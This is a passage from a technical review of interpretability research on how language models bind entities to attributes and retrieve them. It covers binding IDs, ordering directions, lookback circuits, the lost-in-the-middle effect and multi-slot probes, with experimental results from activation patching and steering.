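Feng and Steinhardt next tested which vectors can serve as binding vectors. In LLaMA-13B, they gave both pairs the same ID, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added a different vector to each pair. Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent when the two vectors were close together but recovered when they were far apart, even if the vectors were new mixtures of binding vectors that did not belong to any pair in a real text. Random vectors did not restore accuracy. Binding vectors therefore seem to occupy a continuous region of the activation space, in which a model confuses IDs that are too close.

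They also tested whether binding vectors from one task work in another. They erased the IDs in texts with three people and three countries, then added differences between binding vectors estimated from other kinds of text:

| Source of the vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 88% |
| Both people named first, then both countries | 87% |
| People and the foods they like | 80% |
| Coloured shapes | 71% |
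| People and one-sentence biographies | 47% |
| Random vectors | 31% |
| No vectors added | 30% |

Chance is 33 per cent. The second row comes from sentences such as "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively". Alice and France are not next to each other, so the marker does not simply record which words are neighbours. The transfer was imperfect, though. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes the binding vector as partly dependent on the verb, so "food" would have a somewhat different marker in "Alice prepares food" than in "Alice consumes food".

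Exchanging binding vectors worked better in larger models in both the LLaMA and Pythia families. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested, but not in the smallest ones.

Small networks can also learn to use these IDs, so size may not be what matters most. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right answer is "tall". They used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so the networks could not rely on what the words meant. They then estimated the vectors for the two IDs from half of the entities and swapped them in questions about the other half. The networks switched to the other entity's attribute 100 per cent of the time.

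This happened both in a transformer and in a simpler network without attention. The variety of the training data made the difference. The exchange worked 23 per cent of the time with only five different tokens, and 44 per cent of the time when each token had always been an entity or always an attribute in training. Li and Webb argue that varied data rule out shortcuts based on particular tokens and so push a network towards general markers.

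### A direction that encodes order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, studied what information these markers contain. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They recorded the activations at the box name in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

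In the middle layers, one direction separated the boxes by their order in the list, with the first box at one end and the last at the other. Dai and colleagues call a box's place in this order its *ordering ID*. To find out whether the model used it, they asked what Box Z contained and moved the activations at "Z" along this direction in equal steps:

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
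| Answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The answers moved down the list, even though the question still named Box Z. The model gave "map" twice and skipped "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a fixed-size step can land in the same range twice or skip a range.

The direction could have recorded how many tokens came before each box, which also increases down the list. To check, the researchers put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, which shifted every token in it without changing the order of the boxes. Values along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the number of filler tokens. Steering still worked when they inserted a long run of interjections ("ah, ah") after the first pair. They found similar directions in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

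### Abstract label or order index?

A binding ID could be an arbitrary label, which only shows that two things belong together, or an order index, which means "first" or "second". In a simple list of pairs, these possibilities are hard to tell apart because the pair with binding ID k = 0 is also the first pair.

Feng and Steinhardt's method implies that the markers depend on the order in which the pairs appear. They estimated the vector differences by averaging over the first and second pairs of many texts. This could work only if the model gave the first pair much the same marker every time, because arbitrary labels assigned afresh in each text would have cancelled out in the averages. Position independence is not evidence against an order index, because the researchers moved the tokens after the model had computed their activations, which could have included their original order.

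The best evidence that the markers act as labels is that the model could use new mixtures of binding vectors, which had no established place in an order, as long as the mixtures were far enough apart. This suggests that the model compares markers for similarity and does not need them to be exactly "first" or "second".

Dai and colleagues studied only the activations in the question, but there is also direct evidence that activations at the entities' names record order. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B two texts that put the same objects in the same boxes but listed them in opposite orders, then transferred the activations at the boxes' names from one text to the other. The model then tended to answer with the wrong box, as it would if it were selecting the box marked as second and the transferred activations still recorded the old order.

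An order index could count different things, such as names or whole facts. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities with texts like "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. When the question was about Carol, the activations at its last token nearly always resembled those for questions about a second fact more than those for questions about a third fact.

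Zhou also measured how these activations changed when the question switched from one fact to another, and averaged the change over many lists. He then added the average change to a question about a new list of four facts, with different names and contents. If the model used a shared order index, it should have answered with the fact at the new place in the list:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
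|---|---|---|---|
| Activations closer to the order of facts than of names | 99.2% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Answer moved to the intended fact in a new list | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Same test in short paragraphs | 44.5% | 42.4% | 14.0% |

Random changes of the same size almost never produced the intended answer. When Zhou inserted the activations from a question about the intended fact in the same list, the models gave that answer at least 91.9 per cent of the time. All three models therefore use the order of facts. But the average change captures only part of the information Llama uses, and less of it in paragraphs than in lists.

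When a text gives several facts about each entity, models need more than one index to keep track of the attributes. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts of this kind, such as one saying where a table and a brush were designed and where they were manufactured. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations at the attributes formed a rough grid. Position along one direction indicated the entity and position along the other indicated the relation, each numbered in the order the text introduced them. Moving an attribute's activations out of their cell in the grid made the model less likely to give that attribute as the answer.

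The grid kept its overall shape when the researchers shuffled the attributes of later entities, so it recorded more than word order. It also depended partly on meaning, because relations with similar meanings, such as hating a job and disliking one, had similar places in it. A grid learned from texts on one subject fitted other subjects poorly until the researchers shifted the activations by an average difference.

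Together, these results favour a mixture of the two readings. Models seem to assign markers largely by order of mention, place neighbouring markers close together, and find the matching attribute by similarity. The markers can still be called abstract because they work for new names and contents, but the relation between entity and attribute can affect them.

### Where the account breaks down

Feng and Steinhardt found an exception themselves, in multiple-choice questions. They listed the answer options before the text to be classified, so the model had to bind each letter to its option in advance. One prompt listed "C: Negative" followed by "A: Positive", and the other swapped the letters. They tested Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions, because LLaMA-30B could not do the task in this format.

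Copying only the activations at the end of each option line, from the last part of the word onwards, almost completely switched the model's answers to those of the other text. Both texts had the same words at these tokens, in the same order. If the activations had contained only the option and a binding ID, copying them would have changed nothing, so they must have contained the letter as well. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*, in which the model stores the attribute itself with the entity and so needs no shared marker to connect them.

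The result comes from one model and an unusual format, so it does not show that models handle all multiple-choice questions this way. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studied the usual format, with the question first, in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. Just after the last option, probes could read the winning option's position but not its letter. The letter became readable only near the point where the model had to answer. This looks more like looking up a letter by its position in the list than like direct binding. In Qwen3-8B, however, changing the letters also changed how the activations represented the options' positions, so letter and position were not fully separate.

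What a model learns can also depend on the form of its training examples. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) describes a model that relied almost entirely on token positions when trained on text. After further training on image versions of the same task, where token positions didn't help, it relied mainly on token content. Its accuracy on unfamiliar text examples rose from 37.2 to 69.5 per cent. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that models that process images can use locations in the image as markers to bind features together.

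Most of the evidence for binding IDs comes from short, templated texts in which each attribute is a single token. Longer attributes are harder to study. When Feng and Steinhardt used one-sentence biographies as attributes, they could still replace the person, but replacing the first token of the biography did not replace the whole attribute. The original tests also had only two or three entity-attribute pairs and used models several generations old.

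Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine newer models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups of related items. Order determined the answers at the beginning and end of a list but explained only about 20 per cent of those in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the one the order index pointed to. The middle positions also became harder to distinguish with probes as lists grew longer.

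Crowding among the activations could explain this. Feng and Steinhardt showed that a model confuses binding vectors that are close together, and Zhou found that the activations for later facts lie closer together than those for the first. If so, a model that misbinds in a long list should often give an entity the attribute of a nearby entity. Models can still find the right answer in the middle of a list because they also use information about the particular words in each pair.

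## How does a model find the right attribute when asked?

A marker shared by "Alice" and "France" helps only if the model can use it to find "France" when later asked about Alice. Researchers have traced this retrieval most fully in texts where no attribute changes after it first appears.

### A circuit for looking in a box

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced it through the attention heads of LLaMA-7B. Their texts listed seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with a prompt such as "Box F contains the". The researchers replaced the activations on one path between heads at a time with those from an unrelated text, and kept the heads whose replacement most reduced the probability of the right object. This left 72 heads in four groups:

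1. At the earlier mention of Box F, heads gather information from the surrounding clause.
2. At the mention of Box F in the prompt, heads use this information to detect the position of the right object.
3. At the last token, heads receive this position from the second group and pass it on.
4. Also at the last token, other heads use the position to attend to "apple" and copy it into the answer.

The role of the first group is the least certain, because the researchers inferred it only from where the heads attend. When they kept the 72 heads active and fixed every other head at its average output, the model answered 66 per cent of questions correctly, the same as the whole model. When they kept random sets of 72 heads instead, it answered almost none correctly.

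To check that the second and third groups of heads carry a position, the researchers copied these heads' outputs from a run on one text into a run on another. Suppose the answer in the first text is "computer", the third object. If the heads carried the object itself, the model would answer "computer" in the second run. Instead, it mainly gave the third object in the second text.

Versions of the model with further training on arithmetic got 82 per cent right. The same 72 heads accounted for most of that score, and copying the outputs of the fourth group of heads from an arithmetic-trained model into the original raised the original's score to match. The extra training had strengthened an existing circuit. This is consistent with the finding that training on mathematics makes little difference for boxes whose contents change, because the contents stayed the same in this task.

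### Pointers and addresses

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports a more general pattern in larger models, called a *lookback*. It starts with the *source*, a piece of information at an early token, such as an ordering ID for "second character". The model makes two copies of the source. One copy, the *address*, sits at a later token alongside the *payload*, which is the information to retrieve. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a token further on, usually in or after the question. There the pointer forms a query that matches the key formed from the address, so attention copies the payload to that token.

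This arrangement suits a model that processes a story before the question. Preparing an answer to every possible question would be impractical, but the model can use an address stored with each fact to answer many questions.

The researchers' stories have two characters, two containers and two drinks. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does. The table shows how Llama 3 70B answers when the question is what Carla believes the cup contains:

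| Layers | Token | What its activations hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Names of characters and containers | Ordering IDs: Bob and the bottle are first, Carla and the cup second |
| 33–38 | "coffee" | Address: second character, second container. Payload: second drink |
| By 34 | Last token | Pointer: second character, second container |
| 34–52 | Last token | "Second drink", which the *binding lookback* has retrieved |
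| After 56 | Last token | "Coffee", which the *answer lookback* has retrieved |

The binding lookback retrieves only a marker for the drink's place in the order. This marker is the pointer for the answer lookback and matches a second address at "coffee", where the payload is the word itself.

To test this account, researchers swapped the ordering IDs at the names of the characters and containers. The answer rarely changed, as the account predicts, because the pointer and the address both come from these IDs and so still matched. When they swapped the IDs but held the activations at the two drinks fixed, the addresses kept the old IDs and the model named the other drink.

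### The patch that produced "beer"

The most informative experiment used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The question is still about Carla's cup, so the correct answer changes from "coffee" to "tea". The researchers copied the last token's activations from the second run into the original run, one layer at a time.

After layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the patch had carried over the finished answer. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both questions. According to the account, the activations at these layers hold a pointer to "first drink", because the right drink in the second story is the first one. In the original story, the first drink is beer.

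This is strong evidence because simpler explanations predict other answers. If the patch had carried the drink, the answer would have been "tea", and if it had carried nothing relevant, the answer would have stayed "coffee". The second story did not mention beer, so the patch can only have changed which part of the original story the model used.

The original story has only two drinks, so the patch may have merely made the model reject "coffee", which would also leave "beer". Zhou ran a similar test with lists of four facts, and the results make this explanation much less likely. He took the activations at the end of a question about one list and inserted them into a question about another. If the first question was about the third fact, for example, the model should have answered with the third fact of the other list. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 80.9 per cent of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 72.0 per cent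 and Llama-3.1-8B in 51.3 per cent. A model that only avoided its original answer would have chosen the intended fact about a third of the time.

Zhou also observed Gemma between the two stages. One layer later, the patch began to carry the start of the answer itself, and in one case the model wrote "baked apple crumble". "Baked" came from the answer to the first question, and "apple crumble" came from the list in the model's current prompt.

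### What one character can see

A model asked what Bob believes Carla's cup contains should answer "unknown", because Bob did not see her fill it. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the correct answer becomes "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model changes its answer using a *visibility lookback*. The model forms a marker at the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy there as an address, and sends another to later tokens as a pointer.

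To test this, researchers took a story in which Bob cannot see Carla and inserted activations from a version in which he can. In layers 10 to 23, replacing only the activations at the sentence about visibility was enough to make the model treat Bob as if he could see Carla. After layer 31, replacing only those at the question and the tokens after it had the same effect. Between these ranges, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did. A lookback in these layers would produce this result, because replacing only the pointer or only the address leaves the two mismatched.

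The payload of this lookback is less certain. It may be the ordering ID of the observed character, which would let the model find what that character knows. The question can't be settled with two-character stories, and none of the three models studied could reliably handle visibility among three characters.

"Belief" also has a narrow meaning here. The prompt told the model that characters form beliefs only from what they do or see, so the task was to combine bindings between people, actions and observations. The researchers chose models that do this well and analysed 80 pairs of stories per test, all of which the model had answered correctly, so their account describes successful retrieval. Some other models often failed. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, was right on 53 per cent of stories without visibility and 39 per cent of those with it.

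On stories from BigToM, an existing test of reasoning about beliefs, Llama 3 70B showed lookbacks in similar layers, so the steps may be general. However, the directions in its activations that held the markers were quite different from those in the restaurant stories.

### Three ways to find the right pair

Order is enough to distinguish two characters, but it becomes unreliable in long lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models then combine it with two other signals:

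- The *positional* mechanism retrieves the answer from a place in the list, such as the second group.
- The *lexical* mechanism retrieves it from the group that contains the word in the question.
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer's own token.

In ordinary text, all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers built pairs of texts in which they lead to different ones. The original text reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. The second reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the second run into the original run, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer:

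| Mechanism | What the copied activations point to | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | The group with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |
| None of them | (the patch has no effect) | tea |

Models need something like the reflexive mechanism because attention runs only backwards. "Tim" comes before "tea", so the model can't store information about tea at "Tim" for the question "Who loves tea?" to match. It can instead copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves this pointer and uses it to find "Tim".

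The table doesn't show whether the patch carried a pointer to "pie" or the word "pie" itself. To find out, the researchers changed Ann's food in the second text to cod, which does not appear in the original. The model did not answer "cod", which suggests that the activations held a pointer whose target was missing from the original text. When the researchers applied the same patch one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so it could name a food that was absent from the text.

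The researchers tested nine models on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks, which included lists of musicians, laboratory experiments and vehicles. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms consistently had more influence in the middle of long lists, where the effect of position is weak. Models relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group and more on the lexical mechanism when it came last, as expected from one-way attention.

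When the researchers removed the word that the lexical or reflexive pointer referred to, the model relied on position instead and often answered from a nearby group.

### How the signals add up

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and each w is a weight. N is a bell curve centred on i_P. Its spread, σ, is a quadratic function of the ratio of i_P to the number of groups, so the curve can be wider when i_P is in the middle of the list. 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive terms therefore each raise the score of one group, while the positional term raises the scores of i_P and its neighbours.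 Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Take five groups with the right answer in the third and a positional weight of 10. These weights are made-up numbers for illustration, not measurements from a model. With a spread of 2, the height of the curve is 0.199 at the third group, 0.176 at its neighbours and 0.121 at the ends. Multiplying by 10 gives scores of 1.99, 1.76 and 1.21, which are too close together to favour the right answer strongly. The table compares this with a narrower spread and with an added lexical signal that points to the third group:

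| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 (correct) | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread 0.5 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Spread 2 | 13.1% | 22.6% | 28.6% | 22.6% | 13.1% |
| Spread 2, lexical weight 4 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 95.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

In the second row, the third group is still the most likely single answer, but the model would name one of the two neighbouring groups 45 per cent of the time. A lexical weight of 4 almost eliminates these errors.

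The researchers fitted the formula's weights to Gemma 2 2B's answers about musicians. They then compared the formula's probabilities with the model's, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The full mixture scored 0.95 on average, a uniform guess scored 0.50, and a rule that always chose the exact position scored 0.44.

Position scores worse than guessing partly because the rule puts all its probability on one group and gets no credit for a near miss. When a bell curve replaced the exact position, position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer was in its group, so it explains a good deal but not enough by itself. The 0.95 measures how well the formula predicts Gemma's behaviour in patched runs, where the three signals usually conflict, and is not an accuracy. When the researchers made position agree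 with one of the other signals, the model's answers were consistent with the group both signals pointed to.

### The mix depends on the model's design

All nine of these models encode token position in much the same way in every layer. Many newer models vary this between layers, and some layers don't encode position. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the test on 22 models. The positional mechanism was the strongest of the three in all 13 models with the standard design. In all nine models with newer designs, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism was stronger than the positional one.

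The two groups of models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also examined small models that differed only in design. In one, half the layers attended only to a short window of nearby text, and only those layers encoded position. Its ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones was about half that of the standard model. Limiting the window while keeping position in every layer did not have this effect. A probe identified an item's place in the list with 82.7 per cent accuracy in the new design, against 94.8 per cent in the standard model, but still identified which object went with the item 99 per cent of the time.

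This shift helps with some tasks and hurts with others. On texts of about 16,000 tokens, the new design scored 80.8 per cent, against 35.0 for the standard model, when the task was to return several values for one label. But it did worse when it had to choose between four labels, each made of four words and paired with its own number. It scored 88.2 per cent against 97.0 when the labels had no words in common, and 57.4 against 84.6 when they shared two. In a version with texts twice as long, at least 82 per cent of the new design's errors came from giving another label's number. Most of the standard model's errors were also of this kind, but it made fewer of them. Position seems to be especially useful for telling apart entities with similar names.

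### Why recall is weak in the middle of long inputs

Models tend to recall facts less well from the middle of a long text, a problem known as *lost in the middle*. It still occurs in recent models. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed school mathematics problems at different points in a text and found lower accuracy in the middle. In texts of 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to within four percentage points of their accuracy on problems placed only at the end. The models could solve the problems, so the lower accuracy came from where the problems were placed.

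Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that weaker binding signals may explain the effect. They inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups in a list of boxes and repeated their patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B. The balance of mechanisms hardly changed even when the text was ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence, while the positional mechanism gained some but became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group.

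The made-up weights above show how this could cause errors. If the spread stays at 2 and the lexical weight falls from 4 to 1, the probability of the right answer drops from 95.6 to 52.1 per cent, and most of the remaining probability goes to the neighbouring groups.

Zhou's results support the positional part of this explanation. In lists of up to eight facts, he could steer models more reliably to facts whose activations were far from their nearest neighbour's. The first fact was the easiest to reach and those in the middle were harder, but in most lists facts became slightly easier to reach again at the end. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* also found that removing an object from one box had some effect on other boxes that depended on position, although this mostly disappeared when the prompt began with two worked examples.

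The explanation has several gaps. The filler experiment used one small model and one task, and it measured how much each mechanism influenced the answer when the signals conflicted, not how accurately the model answered ordinary questions. The positional signal also faded across most of the first half of the list, which is not quite a dip in the middle. And when the researchers padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list, the balance of mechanisms still depended mainly on the number of groups. Competition between similar pairs may therefore explain weak recall in a long list, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model would miss a single relevant fact surrounded by unrelated text.

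Other explanations do not involve binding. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes work that attributes the effect to attention favouring tokens at both ends of the input, whatever their meaning. *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026) derives it from the way later tokens repeatedly reuse early ones and the encoding of position favours recent ones.

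Researchers disagree about whether training causes the lost-in-the-middle effect. According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), the effect is inevitable in deep transformers and present before training begins. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) concludes that the architecture makes such a pattern possible but not inevitable. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) produced the pattern by training models on a mixture of tasks, some requiring recall from the whole text and others mainly from its end. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that the severity of the effect also varies with the model, the length of the text and the task. This variation is hard to reconcile with a single fixed cause.

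These causes could operate together, since an architecture that gives less weight to the middle could also weaken the binding signals there. Researchers could test the binding explanation directly by strengthening the lexical signal in a long text and checking whether accuracy in the middle recovers. The closest existing evidence is from Enouen and Galhotra, whose more lexical design scored 58.3 per cent against 47.1 per cent on a broad set of long-text tasks. However, they did not report separate scores for the beginning, middle and end of the texts, so the gain may not come from better accuracy in the middle.

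## Can a model hold two entities in mind at one point in the text?

In the mechanisms described so far, a model retrieves an attribute by attending to the earlier token where the text ascribed it to its entity. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found in *Slot Machines* that a single token can carry the attributes of two entities at once, but that the model they studied uses the second entity's attributes for only some kinds of question.

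### A probe with several slots

The researchers prepared 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story. Each character's description has four sentences and implies one of 15 traits, such as patient, honest or athletic. One character, for example, is bad at poker because his face gives everything away. The researchers ran the prompts through the open model Qwen3-32B and recorded the residual stream in layer 45 of 64 at the full stop of every sentence.

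An ordinary probe gives one answer per token, so it can't report both Alice's trait and Bob's from a full stop in Bob's description. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore trained several classifiers, which they call *slots*, along with a router for each character that decides how much weight each slot gets:

p(e, t) = softmax( Σₖ α(e, t, k) · Wₖᵀh(t) )

Here h(t) is the vector of activations at token t, and Wₖᵀh(t) contains slot k's scores for the 15 traits. The router for character e uses the same activations to compute the weights α(e, t, k), which add up to one. The result, p(e, t), is a probability for each trait character e might have. Training adjusted the slots and routers together to make the predictions as accurate as possible, and the researchers did not assign a meaning to any slot.

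The table shows the probe's accuracy over all characters and tokens:

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |

These figures look low because the probe has to predict the trait of every character described so far, which adds up to 36 predictions over eight descriptions. Only eight of these concern the character being described, and seven concern the one just before. A probe that always got these 15 right and guessed the rest would score about 46 per cent, close to what the probes with two slots achieved.

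In Qwen3-32B, one slot specialised in the character being described and another in the preceding character. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the *current-entity slot* and the *prior-entity slot*. Accuracy was almost perfect for the current character and high for the preceding one. It dropped for characters further back, except the first, whose trait remained readable late in the text. They saw much the same pattern when they trained a separate probe for every combination of token and character, so the routers did not create it.

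The two slots read from nearly unrelated directions in the activations, with a correlation of 0.11 between their weights. A model can therefore store "the current character is patient" and "the preceding character is honest" in one vector with little interference, much as Smolensky's scheme keeps fillers separate when role vectors do not overlap. The similarities between traits also differed across the two slots (a correlation of 0.34), so the second slot is not just a rotated copy of the first.

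### Who came next, and do two traits conflict?

To find out whether the model uses the prior-entity slot, Bogdan and Lindsey used shorter lists that gave six characters one trait each. One list described, in order, Zed (strong), Alice (tall), Bob (cool), Carol (funny), David (brave) and Elaine (organized). They asked the model who came after Alice. If Bob's tokens record that the preceding character is Alice, the model could find the answer by searching for that record.

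They tested this by activation patching, with a second list in which Alice and Carol had swapped places, so that David came after Alice. They copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the second list into the first. These sentences were identical in both lists, and only the preceding character differed. The patch made the model more likely to answer "David" and less likely to answer "Bob". Patching the keys had a larger effect than patching the values, which suggests that the model uses the preceding character's name as an address for finding the next one.

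Another test asked whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. None did, but the researchers tried to make the model answer "yes" by *steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations. At the word "cool" in Bob's sentence, they subtracted the direction for "the preceding character is tall" and added the direction for "the preceding character is uncool". They estimated these directions by averaging activations over 1,000 other lists. Patching would not have worked, because activations from a list where neighbours did have opposite traits might already contain the conclusion that they did.

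Steering made "yes" more likely, and steering in the opposite direction made it less likely. Steering had these effects when it changed the input to the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes one token at a time, but not when it changed the keys and values that attention uses. The model therefore seems to compare the two traits at Bob's token, where both are present.

### Information the model does not use

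The same slot had almost no effect on simpler questions. In one test, the list said that Alice was funny, and the model had to say whether anyone was tall. The researchers inserted activations from a version in which Alice was tall. Inserting them at Alice's tokens made the model more likely to say "yes". Inserting them at Bob's tokens, which should have recorded that the preceding character was tall, changed almost nothing.

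They got a similar result when they asked the model to name the tall character. In a second list, Alice and Carol had swapped traits, so Carol was tall. Copying the activations at Alice's and Carol's sentences shifted the answer to Carol, but copying those at Bob's and David's sentences did not. Bogdan and Lindsey also mention that steering the prior-entity slot had no effect when the model had to recite the whole list.

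These results refine the earlier distinction between information that a probe can decode and information that a model uses, because they show that use can depend on the question. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a simple case of unused information, in which a probe recovered the right answer in 73.9 per cent of the cases where the model had named the wrong one. The prior-entity slot is more complicated, because the model uses it to decide whether Alice and Bob conflict but not to answer whether anyone is tall.

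Bogdan and Lindsey later co-authored a broader Anthropic study of such differences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The prior-entity slot might belong to the automatic part, but that is a guess.

The patching tests are also limited because Alice's original tokens were always available. They show that the model uses those tokens over the copy on Bob's tokens, but they don't rule out that it could retrieve a binding from the copy. A harder test would force two bindings onto the same token.

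### "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food"

Bogdan and Lindsey tried to do this with pairs of sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Linguists call this construction right-node raising. *The Semantics of Resource Sharing in Lexical-Functional Grammar* treats NAFTA as the object of both verbs in a similar sentence, "Bill supported, and Hillary opposed, NAFTA".

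The two sentences contain four bindings:

| | prepares | consumes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | food | drinks |
| Bob | drinks | food |

Each person and each verb goes with both objects, so a model has to represent which person goes with which verb for each object. A list of the associated words at "food" would contain Alice, Bob, prepares and consumes, as would the list at "drinks". Fodor and Pylyshyn raised the same difficulty with John, Mary, Bill and Sally.

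Word order makes the problem worse. The model has not yet read "food" when it processes "Alice prepares", so it can't connect either person to the food until it reaches that word. It then has to represent both bindings at the same token.

The researchers wrote 100 versions of these sentences and tested all four bindings in each. They began the model's answer with words such as "Alice is the one who prepares" and recorded whether the next word was the right object. Guessing between the two objects would be right 50 per cent of the time.

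A model can score 75 per cent on average even if it has lost half of the bindings. Suppose it stores only that Alice prepares food and Bob prepares drinks. It will answer both questions about preparing correctly and have to guess on both questions about consuming, so its expected score is (100 + 100 + 50 + 50) / 4 = 75 per cent. Accuracy differed clearly between the four questions, as it would if models stored some bindings better than others.

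Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger open models, including Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, also made regular errors, as did older closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the most advanced models at the time, answered correctly most consistently.

Two control conditions help to explain the errors:

- In the *separated* condition, each binding had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." Most models were almost perfect.
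- In the *flipped* condition, the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." The model could then store one binding at "Alice" and the other at "Bob". Models did much better than on the original sentences.

The separated condition shows that the models could handle four bindings between the same words. The flipped condition shows that sharing an object between two people was not enough to cause the problem. Both results support the explanation that models struggle to store two bindings on one token. However, the flipped sentences may be more familiar English, which could account for some of the improvement.

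It is unclear how Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeed. They might combine each person and verb into a single vector, so that "food" carries one vector for Alice preparing and another for Bob consuming. They might place each pair in a separate slot. Or they might store one binding at "food" and the other at the full stop, so that neither position has to hold both. The models' accuracy is consistent with all three possibilities, and Bogdan and Lindsey did not examine the models' internals.

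The test also required models to answer immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning will often split such a sentence into "Alice prepares food" and "Bob consumes food", which gives each binding its own token. The errors therefore show what models have trouble doing while reading, and may rarely appear in the final answers of models that reason first.

### When the user and the assistant take turns

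In a conversation, a model also has to distinguish the user's statements from its own. The simplest way would be to keep the user's information in one slot and the assistant's in another. To look for these slots, Bogdan and Lindsey had the user and the assistant take turns describing characters, then trained a five-slot probe on Qwen3-32B.

The current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared again, but neither belonged to a particular speaker. In both user and assistant turns, the prior-entity slot held the character the other speaker had just described. Another slot held characters the current speaker had described earlier.

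The researchers also had each speaker describe themselves in one turn, with sentences such as "I wake at dawn". The model represented these traits in the same way as those of fictional characters. The only difference between the speakers was that information from the user remained slightly easier to read in later turns than information from the assistant.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar, et al., 2026) reports a similar result in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using dialogues in which the user and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. The directions for the current speaker's emotion were closely similar in user turns and assistant turns, and nearly at right angles to the directions for the other speaker's emotion. The pattern was the same when two ordinary characters replaced the user and the assistant.

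Lindsey worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent, but they used different models and methods and examined different attributes. Their results also differ on one point: emotions that were similar in one set of Claude's directions were also similar in the other, whereas traits were organised quite differently in Qwen's two slots.

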